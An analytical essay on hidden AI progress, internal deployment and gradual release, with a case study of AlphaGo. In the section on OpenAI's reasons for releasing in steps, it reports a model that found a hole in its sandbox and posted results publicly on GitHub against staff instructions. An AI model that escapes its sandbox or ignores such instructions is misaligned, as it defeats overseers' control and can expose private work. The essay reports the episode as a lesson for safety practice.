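# Hidden algorithmic progress and sudden capability jumps in AI

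## What is hidden progress, and when does revealing it look like a jump?

Hidden algorithmic progress is AI research that a developer has finished but kept to itself. It includes better ways of training models, and sometimes whole models that nobody outside the company has used. Some people in AI governance argue that this progress builds up and then reaches the public all at once, faster than governments, firms and other researchers can adjust. People who find this convincing tend to want developers to publish more, or at least to release a series of modestly better systems so that everyone can get used to them. The second policy is gradual release, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls iterative deployment.

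### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Those discussed here are mostly large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next piece of text in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Researchers track the average error as log-perplexity, where lower is better.

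A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. This stage, called post-training, produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Almost none of this is visible in the finished product. Someone using a chatbot cannot see which data the developer threw out or the order of the training. Many developers also keep a model's trained parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, but the download does not include the training method, which stays private unless the developer publishes it too.

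### Getting more out of the same computing power

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, or more capability with the same amount. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites as examples the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, and the arrival of reasoning models. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches last year's score with a quarter of the computing power, the gain is 4. A developer that uses as much computing power as before then gets a model about as good as the old method would have produced with four times as much.

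OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, with about as much compute as it used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From such comparisons, the essay estimates a two- to fivefold gain per year. Its best guess for all of training is higher, about tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Published estimates for pretraining have error bars from 1.1 to 300.

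Secrecy is part of the reason for that spread. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took to train, and they have too little data on post-training to estimate a trend. One of the estimates also assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any moment, which is false if companies hide methods from one another. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

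According to the essay, much of the measured gain probably comes from better data, so a hidden advance may be a well-cleaned data set more than a clever algorithm. The essay also reports that some improvements help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A small laboratory that learned of such an improvement would gain much less from it than a rival with a large data centre.

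### Putting capability on a scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores depend heavily on how hard the tasks are. In a data set from Epoch AI, one version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gets 78% on a mock high-school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A benchmark usually stops being useful within one to three years, as models approach full marks.

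The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid both problems. It combines 41 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection into a single score per model, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index still has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can train towards particular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model can score low overall despite being very good at its one job.

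### Hiding the method and hiding the result

Method secrecy is hiding how a system was built, and capability secrecy is hiding what a system can do or that it exists. A company can practice either one without the other. It can publish a model's scores but not how it built the model, or it can publish a paper on a training technique without mentioning the strongest model it has trained that way.

A clear case of method secrecy comes from November 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data on the pace of Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's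 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap.

Secrecy about capabilities can be partial. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Using a system within the company before, or instead of, releasing it publicly is called internal deployment. Outsiders knew that the model existed and that Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but they could not test it.

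The internal lead is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to see it. For example, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Publishing science and code helps competitors catch up, but a developer can help everyone else see what is coming by disclosing its capabilities and plans, which requires little technical detail. A complaint about secrecy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of information is being withheld.

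### Overhang

The word "overhang" is also ambiguous, because people use it for at least three situations. In a hardware overhang, the world already has enough computing power for a far more capable system and lacks only the right algorithm. Bostrom uses the phrase for a scenario in which one last algorithmic invention sets off an explosive rise in machine intelligence. Nobody has the capability before that invention, so there would be nothing to disclose in advance.

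OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" in a different sense, to mean the gap between what AI systems can do now and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. As a sign of this gap, it reports that OpenAI's typical power user draws on seven times as much "thinking power" as its typical user. These systems are already on sale, and the gap closes as people learn to use them.

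In the argument about hidden progress, an overhang is capability from unpublished advances that a developer already has, or could easily reach with its existing methods, but that the public has not yet seen. This is the only kind of overhang in which the harm comes from a reveal, the moment when something hidden becomes public.

### Why a steady lead does not produce jumps

In a small model, hiding more progress only sometimes leads to a bigger shock when the company stops hiding it.

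Suppose a single developer whose internal capability rises by a steady *g* points a year, so that at time *t* it stands at *C* + *gt*. The developer releases a model every *T* years, and each release matches what the company had internally *d* years earlier, where *d* is the internal lead. A release at time *t* then shows the public a capability of *C* + *g*(*t* − *d*). The next one shows *C* + *g*(*t* + *T* − *d*). Subtract the first from the second and the lead drops out:

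public step = *g* × *T*

A company that stays two years ahead of its own releases makes the same size of public step with each release as one that stays two weeks ahead. The lead determines how out of date the public's view of progress is. Just after a release, the best internal system is *g* × *d* points better than anything outsiders can use, and the gap widens until the next release.

The examples here set *g* at 15 ECI points a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI found for the best public models after April 2024, up from about 8 before. A later Epoch AI fit gives 14 since September 2024. At 15 points a year, quarterly releases produce steps of 3.75 points, and a constant six-month lead leaves the public 7.5 points behind on release day. The table varies one or two things at a time, and its figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

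| What the developer does | Public step (points) | Position against the old trend of 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Releases every quarter, constant lead | 3.75 | On it |
| Releases nothing for a year, constant lead | 15 | On it, after a year of silence |
| Releases every quarter, lead falls from nine months to three | 11.25 | 7.5 above |
| Releases every quarter, *g* doubles to 30 | 7.5 | 3.75 above, and rising each quarter |
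| Releases nothing for a year, *g* doubles to 30 | 30 | 15 above |

Skipping releases is the easiest way to get a large step. A fifteen-point step after a year without releases would match the public trend, so it is not a capability jump in the strict sense of a rise well above what that trend predicted. It would still feel abrupt to anyone who had been using the previous model, since it is three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and it would surprise people who had mistaken the silence for a slowdown. If other companies keep releasing models during that year, the public frontier keeps moving, and the silent company's eventual release adds only whatever lead it has over them.

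A shrinking lead, by contrast, lifts public capability above its old trend line. If the lead falls from *d*₁ to *d*₂ between two releases, the step is *g* × (*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₂). The lead might shrink because a company decides to sell its best internal system immediately, or because someone leaks it. At a given pace of progress, the size of the initial lead limits the jump, because the excess over trend can never be larger than *g* × *d*₁. While a company is building up its lead, its public steps are smaller than its internal progress, so outsiders see what looks like a mild slowdown before any later jump.

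The remaining route is a rise in *g* itself. A recent estimate from METR makes a doubling more plausible. According to The Indian Express, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, measured on Anthropic's own version of the index. Outsiders learn of such a change only after the delay *d*, and they may misread it. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that reading fails once the internal models are included.

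One reasonable test for a jump is whether a release scores above the 90% prediction band of Epoch AI's later fit. For June 2026, the upper edge of that band is about five points above the trend. By that standard, the shrinking lead in the table counts as a jump. A doubled *g* with quarterly releases would not count until the second release.

Points on an index may also understate the change people experience. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. If that relation held, a 3.75-point step would mean tasks about 1.7 times as long, a 15-point step tasks eight times as long, and a 30-point step tasks 64 times as long. The relation may well not hold for steps that large.

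Internal progress is smooth in the model, but real research may come in lumps. Bostrom suggests that when development is closed, access to algorithmic breakthroughs might be "more lumpy, stochastic, and local" than access to computing power. A large enough breakthrough would cause a jump even at a laboratory that published all its results immediately, so a jump alone is poor evidence of hidden progress.

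### The argument as a chain

The case against hidden progress depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the other four are true. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

1. Developers hide advances, whether methods, finished systems or both.
2. The hidden advances accumulate. In the model's terms *d* grows, or a rise in *g* stays out of sight. This requires that rivals do not soon make the same discovery independently (rediscovery) and that departing staff do not take it with them.
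3. The reveal puts public capability well above its trend. For that the lead has to shrink quickly, or the hidden acceleration has to come out in one go.
4. People are surprised, which supposes that they were relying on the public trend and had no better source, such as a company's own disclosures about systems it has not released.
5. Surprise harms preparation. Bostrom expects foresight to help societies plan and adapt, and the argument needs this to be true in practice: people who could have seen the advance earlier would have done something useful with the time.

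## Why do some argue that openness and gradual release prevent surprises?

The five-claim chain is a reconstruction from several sources, and each of the main ones defends only part of it. Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect the development of very advanced AI. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wrote about American military research in the 1980s, and OpenAI explained why it puts its models on the market. All three share the idea that people cope better with a powerful technology if they have watched it develop.

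### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

Bostrom first circulated his analysis in 2016 as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. He treats openness as a set of separate choices, because a developer can share one thing and withhold another.

| What the developer shares | What Bostrom expects |
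|---|---|
| Source code and science | Techniques spread faster and the race gets closer; outsiders gain less general foresight |
| Data | Much the same, with added privacy problems; many data sets help with only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as little else leaks out with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Outsiders can foresee and adapt; the race may get worse |
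| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and eases the pressure to cut corners |

Disclosure of capabilities is the kind of openness relevant to surprise. Bostrom thinks it would show a government when and where to intervene if it wanted to keep control of advanced AI, perhaps by nationalising a project. He also thinks better forecasts of the risk that developers lose control of their systems would attract more investment in prevention where it is most needed. He is modest about the benefits, calling them "diffuse", and gives no example of a society that used such foresight well. The fifth claim, that surprise harms preparation, is plausible in his paper but untested.

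Bostrom is more worried that openness could shrink a leading developer's advantage over its rivals. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to add after the rest of the system is finished. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can add it and still be first. If the rival is two months behind, the developer has to choose between adding it and keeping the lead, and if there are enough developers, one will probably skip it. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance, for example if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

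This lead over rivals is separate from the internal lead *d*, which a developer could shorten by publishing only test results. But rivals would see those results too, and Bostrom cites a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in which more transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, even if it reveals nothing about how to build the system.

He also suggests that openness about code has little downside while advanced AI is far off, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A project could therefore start open and close later. This could make surprises more likely if the project also stops disclosing its capabilities when it stops publishing its code, because outsiders could no longer follow its progress when they most need to.

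### Kantrowitz and the weapon of openness

Kantrowitz (1989) made an earlier and bolder case in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*, arguing that in a long peacetime rivalry an open country gains more from its openness than its adversaries gain from reading what it publishes. The title comes from Niels Bohr, who thought that secrecy was the best weapon of a dictatorship and that openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information people need for public decisions.

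His explanation is that openness helps people correct mistakes. Errors that embarrass nobody important are easy to correct. He calls others "cherished" errors, because powerful people have invested money or prestige in them. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute turns political and the stronger side wins. This matters most for large advances, which require invention and involve many mistakes. Secrecy also helps people hide waste and failure, and Kantrowitz thought this habit spreads gradually through an organisation. He thought secret research succeeded in the Second World War because the organisations were new and the habit had not had time to spread.

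Applied to AI, this part of the essay gives a reason to worry less about hidden progress. If secrecy slows a laboratory down, its hidden lead should shrink over the years as more open rivals catch up, contrary to the claim that hidden advances accumulate. The exception would be a young organisation whose staff still have the habits of open science. AI companies that hired from a field used to publishing might be in this position for a while.

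Kantrowitz's cryptography example better supports the case for openness. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open academic research on codes because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure, or lead to codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that Inman was assuming a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets could find things that large secret agencies had missed. If so, open research gives a country "early warning" of what an adversary might be able to do. For this reason, he wanted small unclassified programmes alongside the classified ones. Academic AI research could provide similar warning, although it would show only what is possible, not what a particular company has already built.

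The evidence for the essay's broad thesis is thin. Kantrowitz admitted in a Reason profile, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, that he would like to know the history of secrecy better so that he could make a better case. The thesis also has obvious counterexamples. Private companies routinely develop products in secret and continue to function, and the NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

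The argument for openness depends largely on whether secrecy harms a developer more as time passes. If the harm stays about the same, a rich developer can continue to withstand it and keep its lead. Kantrowitz asserts that the harm grows, but he doesn't show it. Long-lived secret organisations have not obviously declined, though it is hard to know how they would have done in the open.

### OpenAI's reasons for releasing in steps

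OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the case for gradual release. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The case contains several arguments that usually appear together but depend on different facts.

One argument is that if AI arrives in steps, people can try each system for themselves, policymakers can write rules and the economy can adjust while the stakes are relatively low. This is the argument that bears directly on surprise, and it holds only if the public can use the systems or at least see what they do.

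Another argument is that gradual release helps the developer learn. OpenAI points out that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so it is hard to plan in the abstract. It would rather release a weaker system, find out what goes wrong and use the lessons for the next one, so that there are fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

That second benefit does not require a public release, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows. The company gave its own staff limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In one evaluation it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on the public site GitHub, although staff had told it to post them only on Slack. OpenAI withdrew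 access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It presented the episode as a success for iterative deployment. People inside the company did learn from it, but outsiders found out because OpenAI chose to publish an account.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, would be easier to make safe. Defenders of its strategy add that starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely because it avoids a hardware overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year and developers leave a promising method alone for five years. The first developer to use it can then apply 32 times as much computing power as it could have at the start, so progress that might have come in five yearly steps comes in one.

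Early release could easily backfire, because early successes attract investment that pays for more hardware. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defends OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute" and its push to build data centres around the world. If early releases bring that construction forward, the next big algorithmic improvement will have more hardware to run on and could cause a larger jump than if releases had started later. Starting early also leaves less time before advanced AI arrives. Bostrom raises a related worry that safety may fall behind if openness speeds up everything else, since safety researchers already share much of their work.

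OpenAI said in its 2023 plan that it would significantly change its approach if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment was speeding up an unsafe race.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy to a view of how AI progresses. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. On that view, the best preparation was to practise on weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, which is how OpenAI now explains its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI still allows for exceptions, such as giving a risky system only to trusted users.

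Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new text pushed the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This complaint is compatible with supporting gradual release, because it concerns how much evidence of danger should be enough to delay the next step.

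By April 2026, Altman was describing "resilience" as an expansion of iterative deployment. It included countermeasures that work against any new pathogen and the use of AI to secure critical software. He wrote that society needs time to understand and absorb each level of capability, and he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. This policy goes well beyond expecting people to adjust as a company keeps releasing products.

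OpenAI's chief scientist went further in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years if AI development continued on its current path, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. By "jumps" he seems to mean large improvements, whether or not they are above trend. He also recalled wondering how to alert people to what was coming when early results in mid-2023 convinced him that reasoning models would work. OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024.

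### What continuity does and doesn't guarantee

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) states the assumption about smooth progress more precisely. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. It argues, among other things, that large jumps are rare in the history of technology and that ordinary scaling tends not to produce them.

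They need the assumption because it lets them test their safety methods on each generation of systems and plan only for capabilities that could plausibly appear soon. If AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

All of this concerns what a developer sees. Even if a company's internal progress is continuous, it can surprise everyone else by going a long time without a release. Continuous progress allows a developer to release gradually but doesn't guarantee that it will.

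Shah and colleagues also set no limit on how fast capabilities may rise in calendar time, because AI systems might come to do much of the research. This is a problem for the argument that gradual release lets society adapt. Suppose progress speeds up from 15 points a year to 60. A developer could keep each public step at 3.75 points by releasing a new model about every three weeks instead of every quarter, but people would still have to absorb four times as much change in a year. Frequent releases would not make legislatures and schools work any faster, and only slower development would reduce the pace of change.

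OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting this. Its *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would let the world coordinate to slow frontier development when needed, so that society's resilience can keep up.

OpenAI's account of continuity is still vague. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, complains that the company's messaging about the pace of progress is confusing and that its plan for superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions. The complaint about clarity seems fair, because "continuous" could mean that capability rises smoothly with computing power and research effort, which is how DeepMind uses the word, or that it rises slowly enough for people to keep up. The case for gradual release requires progress to be continuous in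 both senses.

### Which objections break the chain?

Someone can accept all five claims and still oppose gradual release because it feeds competition. A successful product shows rivals what is possible and helps them raise money to copy it. On this view, the public is less surprised, but developers have less room to pause, which was Bostrom's worry. If competition makes every developer move faster, *g* also rises and the public steps get bigger, even if everyone releases on schedule, so gradual release would help cause the jumps its supporters want to prevent. How much competitors speed up after a public demonstration is an empirical question. A published table of test results would probably help them less than a product they can use and study.

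One objection to the fifth claim is that small steps dull people's alarm. If each system is only a little better than the last, people may never decide that they have to act. Altman's comments on GPT-2 suggest how this could happen. In retrospect, he calls the concern about releasing the model "a misplaced worry". When a release turns out to be harmless, the caution before it looks foolish, even if it was reasonable at the time, as Brundage says it was. After several such episodes, people may pay less attention to a warning that is correct. A sharp but harmless shock might then prepare people better than years of gradual releases, though this is speculative and nobody can count on such a shock. Still, the fifth claim requires evidence that people act on the progress they notice.

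People may not notice what released models can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense". If that is right, a model's abilities can still surprise most of the public months after it goes on sale. Release would help the minority who follow the field closely, which might be enough if they include the right officials.

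OpenAI also profits from releasing models, so it has a motive to believe that releasing them is good for safety. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes Altman's principles as also justifying the company's business decisions. Secretive developers have motives too. Bostrom observes that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are, so they can easily rationalise keeping outsiders away. Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness, and thought that officials with access to secrets have the opposite bias because the access gives them power.

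This is a reason to give little weight to a company's own judgement that its releases have made the world safer, though it doesn't make any of the five claims false. It is also a reason to look at what the company does when following the argument would cost it money. Disclosing a strong model that it does not plan to sell, as Anthropic did with Model 2, would be better evidence that a company wants the public to see what is coming than another product launch would be.

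## Was AlphaGo's 2016 victory a surprise because the work was secret?

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Some researchers had thought such a result was ten years away, and Lee himself expected to win. DeepMind had also kept an earlier win over a professional secret for more than three months. The match therefore looks like a clear case of hidden progress, and that claim is unusually easy to check because DeepMind later published ratings for the main versions of the program.

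In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can search that many possibilities. In 2015, 18 years after a computer beat the world chess champion, the best Go programs still played only at the level of strong amateurs.

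### From a closed match to a published method

AlphaGo first played a professional, Fan Hui, behind closed doors on 5–9 October 2015. Fan had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five faster, informal ones. A University of Alberta chronology calls the contest a "secret match".

| Date | Event | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | Nothing |
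| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces the result, with a paper in *Nature* | The games and the method |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | The match, live |
| Around New Year 2017 | An account called "Master" beats leading professionals 60–0 online | The games, but not who was playing |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 | The match |
| 18 October 2017 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games | The results and the method |

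AlphaGo's win over Fan stayed hidden for 110 days. DeepMind submitted its paper after 33 days, peer review took another 55, and the announcement came 22 days after acceptance. Most of the delay was due to the journal's ordinary publication process, but it still kept outsiders from seeing what DeepMind had, which is enough for the argument about hidden progress.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with tree search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a policy network that gives each legal move a probability. They trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it picked the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier copies of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The resulting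 network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team first trained it on whole human games, it memorised their results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself.

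To choose a move, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the move's average result so far and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore began with moves that a good human might consider, then concentrated on the ones that worked. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end using a much cruder policy. When time ran out, the program played the move it had tried most often.

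AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had used since 2006. Other groups had already published networks that predicted moves, though less accurately. The most original part of AlphaGo was a value network that judged positions well enough to be useful.

### What did experts expect before January 2016?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away", and cited three works in support. Two date from 2000 and 2002, so they are weak evidence of expectations in 2015. In the third, a 2014 *Wired* article, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, gave roughly the same estimate.

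Other people in the field were less pessimistic. Brundage collected several of their views in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee match. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was five years away at most. One person at a meeting of game-AI experts around the same time said participants generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass the best humans in about four years, which was one year too early.

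Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, so "experts expected another decade" describes only Coulom and whoever agreed with him. Coulom knew the subject well, and his surprise deserves some weight. But a forecaster who trusted Yamashita's line, or even Bowling's upper limit, would have been much less surprised.

### How far above the trend was it?

The 2016 paper rates players on the Elo scale, on which a player 230 points ahead should win 79% of games. That gap corresponds to roughly one amateur grade. Silver and colleagues anchored the scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and its rival Zen 1,888, while AlphaGo reached 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 when spread over many. Single-machine AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it a four-stone head start.

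Whether AlphaGo's victory was a capability jump depends on which trend one extends, and the early data are poor. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that at the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against strong Taiwanese players who each gave it an 11-stone head start, which puts it at about 6 kyu. By 2015 Crazy Stone and Zen ranked 6 dan online, a gain of 11 grades in 18 years. Zen had already reached 5 dan in 2011, so only one of those grades came in the last four years.

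| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Elo rating | Points above Crazy Stone | Years of progress at the 1997–2015 pace | Years at the 2011–2015 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 1 graphics processor | 2,181 | 252 | 2 | 4 |
| One machine, 8 graphics processors | 2,890 | 961 | 7 | 17 |
| Many machines, 176 graphics processors | 3,140 | 1,211 | 9 | 21 |

These conversions are crude. The 1997 grade and the online ranks come from different systems, and the AlphaGo version with one graphics processor had two seconds per move while Crazy Stone had five. Still, the table shows why people who agree about the facts can disagree about the size of the jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of many technologies by the research group AI Impacts, counts a jump as substantial if it delivers at least ten years of progress at once. AlphaGo's jump was slightly less than ten years of progress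 on the long trend and much more than ten on the recent one.

AI Impacts hasn't settled whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump. It found no jump equivalent to ten years of progress in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, but Go is not among its finished case studies. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of projects in which the group calls Go, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also leaves open whether AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that played several games, was a jump. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which is compatible with a sudden burst at the end.

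### Did money and computing power cause the jump?

Brundage's main explanation is that DeepMind put far more resources into Go than anyone had before. It had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program. The version that beat Fan used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, which suit neural networks, while Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, and Brundage thought it might not have beaten the newest version of Zen.

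His point about staff is hard to dispute, but the ratings don't support the idea that AlphaGo's strength came mostly from the huge cluster. Going from one graphics processor to two added 557 rating points. With eight, on a single machine, AlphaGo was already level with Fan Hui, and another 168 processors added only 250 points. Training didn't use an extreme amount of hardware either. It took about a month on 50 graphics processors, though this leaves out the experiments that failed.

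Silver and colleagues also tested the program with parts removed, which helps show how much each part contributed to the gain. With the policy network and quick games but no value network, single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,416, which is 487 points above Crazy Stone. That gain came from a kind of method that others had already published, with a better network and more hardware. The value network added 474 points and the cluster 250. Removing the parts in a different order would change the shares somewhat, but by this count roughly two fifths of the jump came from the component that outsiders were least likely to have read about.

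Secrecy also limited what people knew about the effort. The game-AI experts who thought a big company could speed up progress didn't know that one was already working on Go. According to computer-go.info, large companies were probably sponsoring Go research privately before 2016. If DeepMind had announced in early 2015 that it had a large team working on Go, even without describing its methods or results, some experts would probably have predicted an earlier win.

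### The precursors were public

DeepMind itself had published part of the idea. Over the winter of 2014–15, two groups released papers on neural networks that predict expert moves. One group was from the University of Edinburgh, and the other included David Silver and Aja Huang, who went on to lead the AlphaGo work. The networks played without search, choosing the move they rated most likely. Even so, one won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, and the other won 12% against the slightly weaker Fuego.

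The network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, but Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations for every move and the network looked at none. Someone who noticed this could have guessed that adding search to a better network would make a much stronger player, and several programmers did. Facebook's program Darkforest combined the two and reached a solid 5 dan, a gain of two or three grades in a few months. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly played at around 7 dan, reportedly because its author had added neural networks.

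Public Go programs were therefore already improving faster before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. The best of them was still about four grades below the version that beat Fan. If other developers had kept up Darkforest's pace, they would have closed that gap in about a year. Early gains tend to be easier, so two or three years seems a safer guess. This fits Brundage's view that AlphaGo was "perhaps" a few years ahead of schedule.

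The existence of published precursors is only limited evidence that AlphaGo's victory was predictable. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, who grants that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology but argues that it broke the trend anyway. In his view, the incremental steps in the technology don't form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. Someone who had read every paper in 2015 could have expected progress within a decade, but would have had trouble saying how much or when, and could not have known that a program would beat a professional that October.

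### Why did Lee expect to win?

Professionals had six weeks between the announcement and the Lee match to study the Fan Hui games, which DeepMind had published move by move. Many found mistakes in AlphaGo's play and thought Lee would win comfortably. Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

That was a sensible reading of the games. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500, 360 points above the October version of AlphaGo. A player with that advantage should win 89% of games, and should win a five-game match 5–0 or 4–1 about nine times in ten.

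But Lee did not play the October version. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a later paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates the program that beat Fan at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee at 3,739. On those figures, Lee's opponent should have won about four games in five, and it did. The agreement between forecast and result is partly luck, since five games are too few to measure anyone's rating well. The program's ratings also come from games at five seconds a move, and it played better with the longer thinking time of a match. Lee was therefore probably too confident even about the October version, though the 595 points gained since then were the larger part of his mistake.

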